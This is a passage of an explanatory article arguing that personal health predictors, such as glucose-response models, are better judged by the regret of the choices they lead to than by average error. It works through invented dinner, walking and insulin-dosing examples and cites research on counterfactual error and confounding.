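# Judging personal health predictors by the choices they lead to, not by average error alone

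## How a health prediction becomes a choice

A personal health predictor is a computer model that estimates what will happen in one person's body, such as how much a meal will raise their blood sugar or how a short night's sleep will affect their heart rate the next day. Researchers build these models from wearable sensor data and logs of food, sleep and medication. They mostly judge a model by its average error, the typical distance between the predicted number and the measured one. But the person wearing the sensor has to choose a dinner, a dose or a bedtime, and the predictor is worth having only if it helps them choose well.

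### Two dinners and a sensor

Ruth, an invented example, has type 2 diabetes, doesn't use insulin and wears a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a small sensor that reports her glucose every few minutes. Tonight she will cook either her usual chicken and rice or a lentil stew. She wants the dinner with the lower peak, which is her highest glucose reading in the hours after she eats. An app on her phone predicts a peak of 173 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for the chicken and rice and 158 for the stew, so she cooks the stew.

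The process runs from data to prediction to comparison to choice to outcome, and any step can fail while the others work. The data are Ruth's recent sensor readings, a description of each dinner and whatever else the app has on file about her. Li, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of data helps GlucoFM, a glucose model developed at Google Research. They predicted the peak rise (the peak minus the reading at the start of the meal) for 874 meals that 34 people ate while wearing two brands of sensor. Using only the previous day's sensor trace, the model had an average error of 32.6 mg/dL. Adding the last hour of readings and the meal's nutrients reduced the error to 27.1. Adding fasting glucose, body mass index and diabetes status reduced it to 25.4, the lowest of any model they compared. Of these inputs, only the nutrients differ between Ruth's two dinners. Her body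 mass index is the same whichever she cooks, so it may make both forecasts more accurate but do little to distinguish them.

The prediction has to be personal because people differ in which foods raise their glucose most, and a general table of foods would give everyone the same answer. *Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring with Machine Learning to Identify Metabolic Subphenotypes* (2025) describes 55 people who ate seven standardised carbohydrate meals while wearing a continuous glucose monitor. The food that produced the highest glucose response varied from person to person.

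The comparison then subtracts one prediction from the other, 173 minus 158, which gives the stew a predicted advantage of 15 mg/dL. Ruth makes the choice, and she may overrule the app because she had lentils yesterday. The outcome is the peak that follows. Her sensor records it only for the stew, so she never learns what her peak would have been with the rice tonight.

### The glucose terms

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) sits on the stomach or arm and measures glucose in the fluid between cells. That can differ from glucose in the blood, so the CDC's guide *Continuous Glucose Monitors* still advises an occasional fingerstick test. For most people the target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Time in range is the percentage of the day spent in that range, and the usual goal is 70%, or about 17 hours. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) lowers that goal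 to 50% for older adults. It also sets a goal for meals, that glucose should peak below 180 mg/dL one to two hours after the meal begins. Many countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L) instead, and one mmol/L is 18 mg/dL.

Ruth's decision depends on which of these goals she adopts. If both dinners peak below 180, they score the same on time in range and she has nothing to decide. According to *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes*, several studies set the upper limit at 140 instead, without clearly justifying it, and both dinners exceed that limit. The dinners differ for Ruth only because she cares about the height of the peak.

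Hypoglycaemia is glucose below 70 mg/dL. A bad episode can cause confusion, seizures or, rarely, death, while years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. The American Diabetes Association advises most adults to spend less than 4% of the day below 70 and less than 1% below 54. Papers define "severe" hypoglycaemia differently. In *Factors Associated With Progression From Level 1 to Level 2 Sensor‐Detected Hypoglycaemia*, it means an episode in which the person needs someone else's help to recover. In *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, Khadem, Nemat and colleagues (2026) use it for any reading below 40.

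People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose, so they have to take it. Basal insulin is the background supply that controls glucose between meals and overnight. A bolus is a dose taken all at once to cover a meal or lower a high reading. Taking a second bolus while the first is still working can cause hypoglycaemia (low glucose), so a mistake in dosing is much riskier than a mistake in choosing dinner.

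### Menus, margins and regret

Ruth's action menu is the set of options she is choosing among, including making no change. Her default option is what she would do without the app, which here is eating the rice. The outcome is what follows from her choice, in this case the peak. Utility is how much she values the outcome, counting everything she cares about, including taste and effort. If Ruth would accept a peak 10 mg/dL higher to eat rice, a stew that lowers her peak by 15 mg/dL has an advantage of only 5 mg/dL for her.

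Suppose the true peaks are 171 for the rice and 156 for the stew. The margin is the true difference between the best option and the next best, so 15 mg/dL. Regret is how much worse the outcome of the chosen action is than that of the best action on the menu. Writing J for the cost of an action, here the peak that it leads to:

regret = J(chosen action) − J(best action)

Ruth's regret is 156 − 156 = 0 if she cooks the stew and 171 − 156 = 15 if she cooks the rice. If the menu also includes a frozen pizza with a true peak of 199, the margin stays at 15, but her regret can reach 199 − 156 = 43. Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever she chooses the best dinner, even if the forecast was poor.

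Namazi and Shakeri (2026) apply the same formula to insulin in *From Prediction to Practice*. They give a glucose model nine basal plans or fourteen bolus plans to choose from, including the current plan in each case. Their J is the average Blood Glucose Risk Index over the next four hours, a score that rises as glucose goes too low or too high. The model's pick is the plan with the lowest forecast J, and regret is how much higher the true J is for that pick than for the best plan. They can calculate regret because their simulator can replay the same patient under every plan, which is impossible with Ruth.

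### Average error on five readings

Regret is rare in published work. Two other measures dominate, and both compare a forecast with readings from a single course of events. Suppose Ruth ate the rice one evening last week, and that the app's forecast and her sensor gave these invented readings, in mg/dL:

| Minutes after eating | Predicted | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 116 | 112 | +4 |
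| 60 | 132 | 138 | −6 |
| 90 | 173 | 171 | +2 |
| 120 | 144 | 164 | −20 |
| 150 | 138 | 130 | +8 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign: (4 + 6 + 2 + 20 + 8) ÷ 5 = 8 mg/dL. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root: √((16 + 36 + 4 + 400 + 64) ÷ 5) = √104, or about 10.2 mg/dL. If every gap were 8 mg/dL, both measures would equal 8 mg/dL. The 20-point miss raises RMSE more than MAE because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

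Ruth wanted to know the peak, and the forecast was off by 2 there. An average over the whole curve can just as easily make a forecast look accurate when it gets the peak badly wrong.

### A forecast, an alarm and a comparison

How much average error matters depends on what the person does with the prediction. A passive forecast is a line on a screen showing where glucose is heading. No particular action depends on it, so average error is a fair measure of its quality.

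An alarm turns the forecast into a yes-or-no decision. Khadem and colleagues write that people usually respond by taking some glucose when the alarm warns of a low, or injecting a correction bolus when it warns of a high. In Namazi and Shakeri's version, the alarm sounds if any predicted value in the next 60 minutes falls below a cutoff, which they tune separately from the 70 mg/dL that defines the low itself. A forecast error changes the alarm only if it moves the forecast across the cutoff, so a small error near the cutoff can suppress a warning when a much larger error far from it would not.

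A what-if comparison is the most demanding use of a predictor, because it requires forecasts for several actions when the person will take at most one. The forecasts for actions not taken are called counterfactual predictions. Ruth's app makes what-if comparisons, as do several recent research systems. *MetaPlate* (2026) predicts the glucose response to a planned meal, adjusts the meal's nutrients until the prediction meets a target, and then uses a language model to translate the adjusted nutrient amounts back into foods.

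Huang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Intervention*, use a language model to search for better versions of a meal. It first varies the portions, keeping total energy within 10% of the original, and swaps an ingredient only if that fails. A predictor fitted to each person then scores the candidate meals. On a dataset of 16 people, the predicted two-hour glucose exposure (the area under the curve above the starting level) fell from 214.78 for the original meals to 142.69 for the revised ones. Nobody ate the revised meals, and the same predictor guided the search and scored the result, so a meal whose glucose it underestimates would look like an improvement. A second predictor gave a similar fall, from 229.04 to 159.83, but it was also used for both steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs trials in people.

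### What the published accuracy figures cover

The broadest summary of glucose prediction is *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* (Yang, Abudukeremu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 270 studies. Only 19 reported enough detail for pooling. Their average RMSE was 1.18 mmol/L (about 21 mg/dL, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34), and their average MAE was 0.90 mmol/L (about 16 mg/dL, interval 0.78 to 1.02). A newer glucose model, *PMB-NN* (October 2026), still uses average error, measured by MAE, as its primary measure, though it also checks whether the forecast moves in the right direction when insulin or carbohydrate changes.

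Those averages mostly describe forecasts of an hour or less, and Ruth's peak may come later. When Yang and colleagues grouped the RMSE figures by forecast length, only three estimates went beyond 60 minutes. Those three averaged 1.48 mmol/L, with an interval of 0.13 to 2.83, which is too wide to be much use to her. Within studies that tested several time spans, RMSE grew by about 0.48 mmol/L for every extra half hour, but that trend became uncertain once the reviewers accounted for several reports having used the same public dataset.

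For alarms, the review's pooled sensitivity was 0.77 (the share of real events that the models caught) and its pooled specificity was 0.80 (the share of uneventful periods in which they raised no alarm). The risk after an alarm also depends on how likely an event was beforehand. By the review's calculation, an alarm raises a 5% risk to about 17% and a 30% risk to about 62%. A 17% risk might justify checking the sensor, while a 62% risk might justify eating a snack.

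All of these numbers may be too favourable. Yang and colleagues split the 19 reports into 28 assessments and rated 24 of them at high risk of bias, often because the same person's data might have been used in both training and testing. Of all 270 studies, two tested a model prospectively and seven included a decision-curve or net-benefit analysis, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. The reviewers found no randomised trial showing that patients did better.

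Even a perfect pooled RMSE would not answer Ruth's question. It measures how far forecasts were from what happened after the action each person actually took, while Ruth needs to know the difference between two actions. If the app overestimates both dinners by 21 mg/dL, it still ranks them correctly, but if it overestimates the stew and underestimates the rice by that much, it can rank them wrongly. Errors of that size are harmless when the two meals are 80 mg/dL apart but a serious problem when they are 15 apart, and RMSE doesn't show how far apart the meals are. Yang and colleagues make a related point about alarms, that a low average RMSE can hide clinically important errors during rapid changes or near decision thresholds.

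### When a prediction is actionable

A prediction is actionable when acting on it gives a better expected outcome than the user's default, after accounting for drawbacks and risks. The expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Ruth's default is rice, and she would enjoy the stew less, by an amount she considers equivalent to 10 mg/dL. If the stew's 15 mg/dL advantage is real with probability 0.6, and otherwise both dinners give the same peak, the stew lowers her peak by 9 mg/dL on average. This doesn't make up for the lost enjoyment, so she should cook the rice. A rough forecast could still be actionable if her default were the pizza, because the stew's advantage over pizza is 43 mg/dL.

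Advice can sound specific without meeting this test. In January 2026 the sensor maker Abbott launched Libre Assist, an app feature that rates a meal's likely effect on glucose as green, yellow or orange from a photo or description (Abbott, 2026). It also offers tips, such as choosing plain Greek yogurt over flavoured or eating leafy greens before starches. Abbott describes the guidance as "actionable and personalized", but according to the footnotes, the personalization draws on food preferences the user entered, and nobody should use the feature to make treatment decisions.

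The tips may well work, and Ruth could follow any of them tonight. But that doesn't establish that they would leave her better off than her default, and neither would a high score from people rating the advice. Abbott's *How does Libre Assist work?* (2026) cites a check by diabetes care specialists, whose job was to confirm that they agreed with the predicted impacts, so it is evidence about the colours rather than the tips. For users with a sensor, the app also shows the meal's measured effect, typically within three hours, but if Ruth has eaten her greens first, there is no reading for the same dinner without them. The colours are also coarse, so her rice and her stew could both come out yellow.

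What-if models for sleep and exercise raise the same difficulty. In *Personalized Counterfactual Framework*, Subramanian and Rahmani (2025) fitted a model to each of 20 college students, using smart ring and watch data collected over an average of 7.8 months. The models predicted the next value of average heart rate with an MAE of 4.71 beats per minute. In a simulated low-sleep scenario, the students' predicted sleep scores fell by 16 points on average, with wide differences between individuals. Subramanian and Rahmani checked how often the simulated values stayed within realistic bodily limits, and the median was 96%. A forecast can pass that check and still get the direction of the effect wrong. If an early night would lower a student's heart rate from 70 to 65, a prediction of 75 would also be within the limits. They leave comparing the simulations with real changes in behaviour to future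 work.

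## Why a lower average error can lead to worse choices

Ruth's two dinners show how a less accurate app can give better advice. Suppose that on another evening the true peaks would be 150 mg/dL for the lentil stew and 160 for the chicken and rice. Leaving taste aside, the stew is better by 10 mg/dL. Ruth consults one of two predictors, X or Y, and cooks the dinner with the lower forecast.

| | Stew (true peak 150) | Rice (true peak 160) | MAE | Ruth cooks | Regret |
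|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor X | 170 | 180 | 20 | stew | 0 |
| Predictor Y | 156 | 154 | 6 | rice | 10 |

Predictor Y has less than a third of X's average error, but following it leads Ruth to choose the rice, which is 10 mg/dL higher than the stew. RMSE gives the same values as average error here, because each predictor's errors for the two dinners are equal in size. Ruth's choice depends on the predicted difference between the dinners. X correctly puts the stew 10 mg/dL below the rice, while Y puts it 2 above. The error in this predicted difference, called the effect error, is 0 for X and 12 mg/dL for Y.

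### The error in the difference

Write e_S for the error in the stew forecast and e_R for the error in the rice forecast, each being the forecast minus the true peak. The predicted difference is then

(160 + e_R) − (150 + e_S) = 10 + (e_R − e_S)

so the effect error is e_R − e_S. Any amount that appears in both errors cancels, which is why X's 20-point bias did no harm.

Real errors vary from evening to evening, so the useful quantity is their spread. Let σ_S and σ_R be the standard deviations of the two errors, and let ρ be their correlation, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The standard rule for the variance of a difference gives

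SD of effect error = √(σ_S² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Sσ_R)

If both standard deviations are 10 mg/dL, this simplifies to 10√(2(1 − ρ)). Ruth picks the wrong dinner when the effect error wipes out the whole 10-point margin. Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of that is:

| Correlation between the two errors | SD of effect error (mg/dL) | Chance of a wrong pick | MAE (mg/dL) |
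|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17.3 | 28% | 8 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 24% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 16% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.3% | 8 |

The MAE is the same in every row because it depends only on the spread of the individual errors. A predictor with twice that MAE can lead to better choices. If its errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.95, it leads to the wrong choice about 6% of the time, compared with 24% for the predictor with the lower MAE and uncorrelated errors.

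The correlation between the two forecasts' errors depends on where the errors come from. A sensor that reads low before dinner, a bad night's sleep or a wrong guess about Ruth's response to insulin shifts both forecasts by similar amounts. Leaving out a sauce or misjudging a portion of lentils affects only one. Better data on the lentils would therefore improve Ruth's choice more than data on her body mass index would.

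Some of the error would remain even if the app knew Ruth's usual response to each dinner, because the same meal produces different responses on different days. Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Imprecision nutrition?*, measured this variation in 30 adults without diabetes who lived in a research clinic and ate from a menu that repeated after a week. They compared 1,056 pairs of sensor responses to the same meal, using the average rise in glucose over the two hours after eating. A person's response to the same meal had a standard deviation of about 11 mg/dL. If responses to two servings vary independently by that much, their difference has a standard deviation of 11 × √2, or about 15.6, so 95% of differences should lie within about 31 mg/dL of zero. The measured range was −31.3 to 31.5 for one brand of sensor and −30.8 to 30.4 for the other.

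Participants could eat as much of each meal as they liked, but limiting the comparison to servings within 100 kilocalories of each other made little difference. Someone who tests each dinner once and then sticks with the one that gave the lower result is using a predictor with errors of this size. On one brand of sensor, the third of meals with the lowest responses in the first week were 93% below the average meal in that week's results, but only 48% below it in the second week.

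Merino, Linenberg and colleagues were more optimistic about sensors in *Validity of continuous glucose monitoring for categorizing glycemic responses to diet* (2022). Their 394 volunteers each wore two at once. Two sensors of the same brand ranked a person's meals in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 (1 means identical order), while sensors of different brands agreed less well, at 0.68. Two sensors of one brand probably share some errors, and shared errors leave a ranking intact. But agreement between sensors during one meal is little help to Ruth in predicting whether she will respond to tonight's stew as she did to last week's. When the volunteers ate the same test meal on different days, their responses varied by about 30%, compared with 3.7% between two same-brand sensors recording the same standardised meals. Several members of the team worked for Zoe, a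 personalised nutrition company.

Ruth's case is somewhat better than these repeat-meal figures suggest, because she is comparing two dinners on the same evening, and anything unusual about that evening affects both. It is hard to know how much of the variation this cancels, since she eats only one of the dinners.

### Errors that cross the flip point

The choice changes at the flip point, where the two forecasts tie. With the rice forecast fixed at its true value of 160, the stew forecast could be 100, an error of 50, and Ruth would still cook the stew. If the stew forecast were 161, an error of only 11, she would cook the rice. The direction of an error therefore matters as much as its size, but MAE and RMSE both ignore direction. Underestimating the better dinner or overestimating the worse one widens the predicted gap and does not harm the choice.

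*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026), a paper on when an AI system should use an optional skill, proves the general version for yes-or-no choices. The user chooses wrongly only if the effect error is at least as large as the distance between the true effect and the flip point. That distance is also what the user loses by choosing wrongly, so the regret is never larger than the effect error.

Mistakes near the flip point are more frequent but smaller. Suppose Ruth uses the predictor with unrelated errors and a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. If her two dinners differ by only 2 mg/dL, she picks the wrong one 44% of the time, but her average regret is just 0.9 mg/dL. If they differ by 30, she picks the wrong one about 1.7% of the time, and her average regret is 0.5. Average regret peaks at 2.4 when the dinners differ by about 10. Her actual dinners are therefore almost the worst case for this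 predictor, which would look excellent in a test that only compared stew with frozen pizza.

The economist Charles Manski has made the flip-point argument against how medical researchers judge risk models. They regularly use mean squared error (MSE, the square of RMSE), which Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, calls "disconnected from the objective of optimizing patient care". In his typical case, a doctor chooses between surveillance (watching and waiting) and aggressive treatment. The doctor should treat if the patient's risk of illness is above a threshold, so an error in the predicted risk matters only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of that threshold, and how much it matters depends on how much the patient loses from the wrong choice.

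Suppose a patient's welfare is 1 for staying healthy under surveillance, 0 for falling ill under surveillance, and 0.8 for treatment, whose side effects are the same whether or not the patient would have fallen ill. If the risk of illness is p, surveillance has an expected welfare of 1 − p, so treatment is better whenever p is above 0.2. For a patient whose true risk is 0.30, a model that predicts 0.90 is wrong by 0.60 but leads to treatment, the better choice. A model that predicts 0.19 is wrong by only 0.11 but leads to surveillance, with an expected welfare of 0.7 instead of 0.8, a regret of 0.1. Manski grants that a small MSE suggests the errors hardly matter for care, but objects that a large MSE doesn't show that they do.

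*Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2021) proposes judging a prediction method by its regret instead. The expected regret of a choice between two treatments is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the welfare lost when that happens. Nobody knows the patient's true risk, so Manski calculates the expected regret for every risk that might be true and takes the largest value, called the maximum regret. A method with a small maximum regret is close to the best possible whatever the true risk is.

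An estimate's average error can fall while its regret rises. Suppose treatment now has a welfare of 0.5, which moves the threshold to 0.5, and the doctor's only evidence is one earlier patient of the same kind. The doctor estimates the risk as 1 if that patient fell ill and 0 if not. When the true risk is 0.5, this estimate is off by 0.5 every time, its highest possible average error, but the regret is zero because the two options are equally good. When the true risk is 0.75, the average error is lower, at 0.375. But the estimate now falls on the wrong side of the threshold a quarter of the time, losing 0.25 in welfare each time, so the expected regret is 0.0625, the maximum for any true risk. Always treating, or never treating, has a maximum regret of 0.5, eight times as high.

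Models can also have the wrong form, for instance by assuming that risk rises in a straight line with age when it doesn't. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, examine what happens when doctors apply a conventional threshold to such a model. With more data, the model's estimate settles on a value that may be on the wrong side of the threshold, while a noisier estimate from less data sometimes lands on the right side by luck. In some of their calculations, the maximum regret was therefore lower with a finite sample than with unlimited data. They recommend choosing the threshold together with the model, since the threshold that suits a correct model may not suit a wrong one.

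The regret approach can be hard to apply. Manski assumes the doctor knows the patient's welfare under each outcome, and therefore the threshold. A team that publishes a glucose model for thousands of users knows neither their thresholds nor the options they are choosing between, which helps explain why it reports an average error instead.

### Rare moments in a long average

A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. Suppose 12 of them, about 4%, are below 70 mg/dL. One model misses by 40 mg/dL on those 12 readings and by 8 on the other 276, while a second misses by 10 on every reading. The first model has the lower MAE, 9.3 mg/dL compared with 10, but it might predict 95 when the true value is 55, and someone relying on it would not eat the snack they needed.

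A milder version of this appears in published comparisons. *Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes Using Machine Learning* (2025) compares several models that forecast glucose 30 minutes ahead, using data from six people. The model with the lowest overall RMSE, 22.50 mg/dL, was also the best when glucose was high, but a different model had the lowest RMSE when glucose was low, 28.25 mg/dL. A developer who chose by overall RMSE would therefore have missed the most accurate model for low glucose. However, the top two models differed by only 0.03 mg/dL overall, and six people are too few to settle which model is safer.

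Some lows are also harder to predict than others. When Namazi and Shakeri set their alarms to allow about two false alarms a day, the models gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 49.5% of the lows that began within half an hour of a bolus, compared with 67.6% of other lows. A person who has just taken insulin and is deciding whether to take more needs the forecast most.

### Flat forecasts

A third predictor for Ruth could forecast 155 for both dinners. Its MAE would be 5, lower than X's or Y's, but it would give her no reason to prefer either dinner.

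Forecasts like this do achieve lower average error on real data. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether AI systems that store a person's past ratings learn what the person likes or only how generously the person tends to rate. One of its two datasets was MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. For each of 200 people, the methods received 24 past ratings and predicted 16 others. The simplest method predicted the median of the person's 24 ratings for all 16 films. Ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small to avoid overfitting, used the films' genres to predict a separate rating for each film.

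| Method on MovieLens | MAE | RMSE | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own median | 0.817 | 1.127 | 0.500 |
| Ridge regression | 0.845 | 1.042 | 0.558 |

Concordance is the share of film pairs that a method puts in the right order, counting only pairs that the person rated differently and giving half credit for ties. The median predicts the same rating for every film, so every pair is a tie and it scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. It cannot help the person choose a film, even though it has the lower MAE.

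Ridge regression has the lower RMSE, so changing the error measure reverses the ranking in this case. This is partly because the median of a set of numbers is the constant with the smallest average absolute error, while the mean is the constant with the smallest average squared error. Switching to RMSE does not always solve the problem, though, as Ruth's predictors X and Y showed. Gupta presents the comparison as descriptive, outside the ten he had planned in advance, and a concordance of 0.558 is only slightly better than chance. On his other dataset, of coat ratings, ridge regression also beat the median on MAE (0.914 against 0.923). The language model Phi-4 did about as well as ridge regression on MAE there, at 0.910, but put fewer pairs in the right order (0.599 against 0.637).

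Mood and wellbeing predictors are especially prone to this problem because people tend to give similar answers from one day to the next. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* examines two datasets of stress and happiness ratings. Each person's ratings varied little over time compared with the differences between people, so guessing a person's own average produced fairly low errors. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), a workplace app, predicts answers to a wellbeing questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 6. Predicting the average answer of all users gave a mean squared error of 1.3 on the test data. Predicting each user's own average gave 0.85, and the app's model, which also used activity data, gave 0.78. So 0.45 of the 0.52 improvement came from knowing what the person usually answers. Her usual answer is the same whether or not she takes a walk at lunchtime, so it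 can't help her decide whether to take one.

Training a model to minimise squared error also tends to flatten its forecasts. The best forecast by that measure is the average of all the outcomes that could follow from the available information, and averages vary less than the outcomes themselves. *Expectations vs. Realities* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) proves that whenever the future is partly unpredictable, no single-valued forecast can both minimise squared error and have the same distribution as the real outcomes. In the paper's tests on nine real-world forecasting benchmarks, accepting up to 5% more squared error brought the distribution of forecasts closer to the real one by a median of 17.3%.

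This kind of flatness is harmless if Ruth wants the dinner with the lower average glucose, because she only needs an average. It can mislead her if she wants the lower peak. Suppose the rice always peaks at 180, half the time after one hour and half the time after two, with a reading of 140 at the other time. The forecast curve with the least squared error shows 160 at both times. If the stew always peaks at 165, and always at the same time, the curves make the rice look better by 5 when it is worse by 15. More data would not correct this, because the curve already has the lowest possible squared error. A model that forecasts the height of the peak directly would avoid the mistake.

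### What a small error does guarantee

Accuracy still matters, because the choice is guaranteed to be good when the forecasts for the right options are close enough to the truth. This can be proved in a few lines.

As before, J(a) is the true cost of action a. Let Ĵ(a) be the forecast cost and e(a) = Ĵ(a) − J(a) the error. Call the truly best action a* and the chosen action â. Ruth chooses the action with the lowest forecast, so

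Ĵ(â) ≤ Ĵ(a*)

Replacing each forecast with the true cost plus the error gives

J(â) + e(â) ≤ J(a*) + e(a*)

and rearranging gives

regret = J(â) − J(a*) ≤ e(a*) − e(â) ≤ |e(a*)| + |e(â)|

Regret is therefore at most the sum of the absolute errors on the chosen action and the best one. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring goals from observed behaviour, proves the same bound for choosing the option with the highest estimated value. The middle expression, e(a*) − e(â), is the effect error, and it gives a tighter limit on regret. For predictor X the effect error is 20 − 20 = 0, so X could not have led Ruth to a worse choice, even though the sum of the absolute errors is 40. For predictor Y it is 6 − (−6) = 12, and her regret was 10.

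If a predictor is never off by more than 4 mg/dL on either dinner, Ruth's regret is at most 8 mg/dL. The only wrong choice on her menu has a regret of 10, so she will choose the stew. The limit of 8 applies to any menu where every forecast is that close, whether or not the errors follow a bell curve and however they are correlated.

An average error gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the size of the menu. The errors on the chosen and best actions can't add up to more than the errors on all the actions. With K actions, regret is therefore at most K times the MAE, provided that the MAE covers every action on the menu. This limit is useful for two dinners, and it also holds for the average regret over many evenings, but it is too loose to help much with long menus. *D-JEPA* (2026), a paper on AI planning, describes a case where the forecasts are perfect except that the values of the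 best two options are swapped. If Ruth had 100 dinners to choose from, with a best peak of 150 and a next-best peak of 160, the MAE would be only 0.2 mg/dL and the predicted order almost perfect, but she would still choose the second-best dinner, with a regret of 10.

More accurate predictors usually lead to better choices. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) notes that when costs are linear in the predicted quantities, minimising squared error can also reduce expected regret. It then shows how to train a model on only the part of the prediction error that affects the decision. Reversals as stark as X and Y are easy to construct but may be less common in practice. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), an exploratory test of AI planners found the lowest errors alongside the highest regret, but a preregistered replication did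 not confirm the reversal.

The guarantee fails completely when the average covers only the actions people took, as it does in nearly all published glucose studies. Suppose Ruth eats the rice on 30 evenings. Her true peak is 160 mg/dL each time and her app forecasts 161, so its MAE is 1 mg/dL. For the stew, which she has not tried, the app forecasts 185 mg/dL, but her true peak would be 150. The bound on her regret is the sum of the two errors, 1 + 35 = 36 mg/dL, but her records include only the first. The app recommends the rice, she eats it, and her peak is 10 mg/dL higher than it would have been with the stew. Her log gains another error of 1 mg/dL, so the app's MAE stays the same.

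## Error on actions nobody took, and how to measure it

Ruth never cooked the stew, so her log couldn't show that the app's forecast for it was wrong by 35 mg/dL. The usual way of testing a predictor can miss such errors too. Researchers gather records of what people did and what happened next, fit the model to most of them and measure its error on the rest, called the held-out test set. The held-out records weren't used to fit the model, but they come from the same people following the same habits. If the developer held out six of Ruth's 30 rice evenings, the test would check the rice forecast six times but would never check the stew forecast.

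The behaviour policy is the rule or habit people followed in choosing their actions during data collection. A held-out test estimates a predictor's error under that policy. Ruth's choice also depends on the counterfactual error, the error in forecasts for actions she did not take. She cannot measure it directly, because each evening she eats one dinner and sees one outcome. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes it as driving all of clinical science.

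### Walks that seem to raise glucose

Some predictors are wrong, as well as untested, about the actions a person didn't take, because the way the person chose actions biased the effect they learned. Suppose Ruth sometimes walks after dinner, mostly when she has eaten a lot. In these invented figures for 40 evenings, the walk lowers her peak glucose by 20 mg/dL whatever she has eaten.

| Dinner | Evenings with a walk | Peak with a walk | Evenings without | Peak without |
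|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 16 | 180 | 4 | 200 |
| Light | 4 | 130 | 16 | 150 |

Her average glucose peak is 170 on evenings when she walks and 160 on the others. A predictor trained on whether she walked, but not on how much she ate, will estimate that walking raises her peak by 10. This is confounding by need. She walks when her glucose is heading higher anyway, so the predictor attributes the effect of dinner to the walk.

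On a held-out test of evenings like these, this predictor has an RMSE of 20 mg/dL. A predictor with the correct effect, forecasting 155 with a walk and 175 without, has an RMSE of 25. The wrong predictor has the lower error because a walk is a good clue that dinner was heavy. If Ruth has already gone out and wants to know tonight's peak, she should use the wrong predictor. If she is still deciding whether to go out, its forecasts will lead her to stay home, even though a walk would lower her peak.

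Recording the size of dinner would solve the problem here, provided that size is the only thing that affects both whether she walks and her glucose. In hospitals, extra records cannot always solve it. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, by Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, describes a hospital that gives extra support, such as a follow-up phone call, to discharged patients who score above 10 on a risk index. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient has a 40% risk of readmission without a call, and the call halves that risk. Then 20% of similar patients who get the call return, and the model's estimate looks twice as high as it should be. If the hospital leaves out everyone it called, it can test the model only on low-risk patients. Chen and colleagues call the first distortion outcome bias and the second selection bias.

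### Doses that follow the meal

Insulin is harder still, because a formula ties the dose to the meal. People who inject at mealtimes commonly calculate

bolus = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity factor

The carbohydrate ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity factor is how far one unit lowers glucose. The last term is a correction that applies only when glucose is already high. With a ratio of 10, a sensitivity factor of 35, a target of 140 and a glucose reading of 175, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate calls for 6 + 1 = 7 units.

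Suppose each gram of carbohydrate raises this person's glucose by 4 mg/dL over the next few hours, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 35. In a log with no corrections, every 60-gram meal comes with 6 units, and glucose ends up 240 − 210 = 30 mg/dL higher. Three different models fit that log perfectly. The table shows the change in glucose each predicts for the same 60-gram meal.

| Model | 0 units | 6 units | 8 units |
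|---|---|---|---|
| True effects (+4 per gram, −35 per unit) | +240 | +30 | −40 |
| Insulin does nothing (+0.5 per gram) | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Insulin raises glucose (+5 per unit, carbohydrate does nothing) | 0 | +30 | +40 |

All three models agree in the middle column, the only one the log contains. They also agree for a 30-gram meal with 3 units or a 90-gram meal with 9, so their held-out error is zero. A person who took the dose for which the last model forecast the lowest glucose would inject nothing, and their glucose would end up 240 mg/dL higher.

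Real logs are less rigid. People misjudge portions, inject early or late and add corrections, so doses vary a little for the same meal. But the corrections go to people whose glucose is already high, which brings back confounding by need. Researchers have to test whether the remaining variation is enough for a model to separate the two effects.

### Better forecasts, worse doses

*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of test. It compared two forecasters on ten virtual adults with type 1 diabetes, using an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations describing how the body handles glucose and insulin. One forecaster was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence of measurements in order. The other, from the do-it-yourself automated insulin system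 Loop, uses fixed rules to calculate the effects of carbohydrate and insulin separately.

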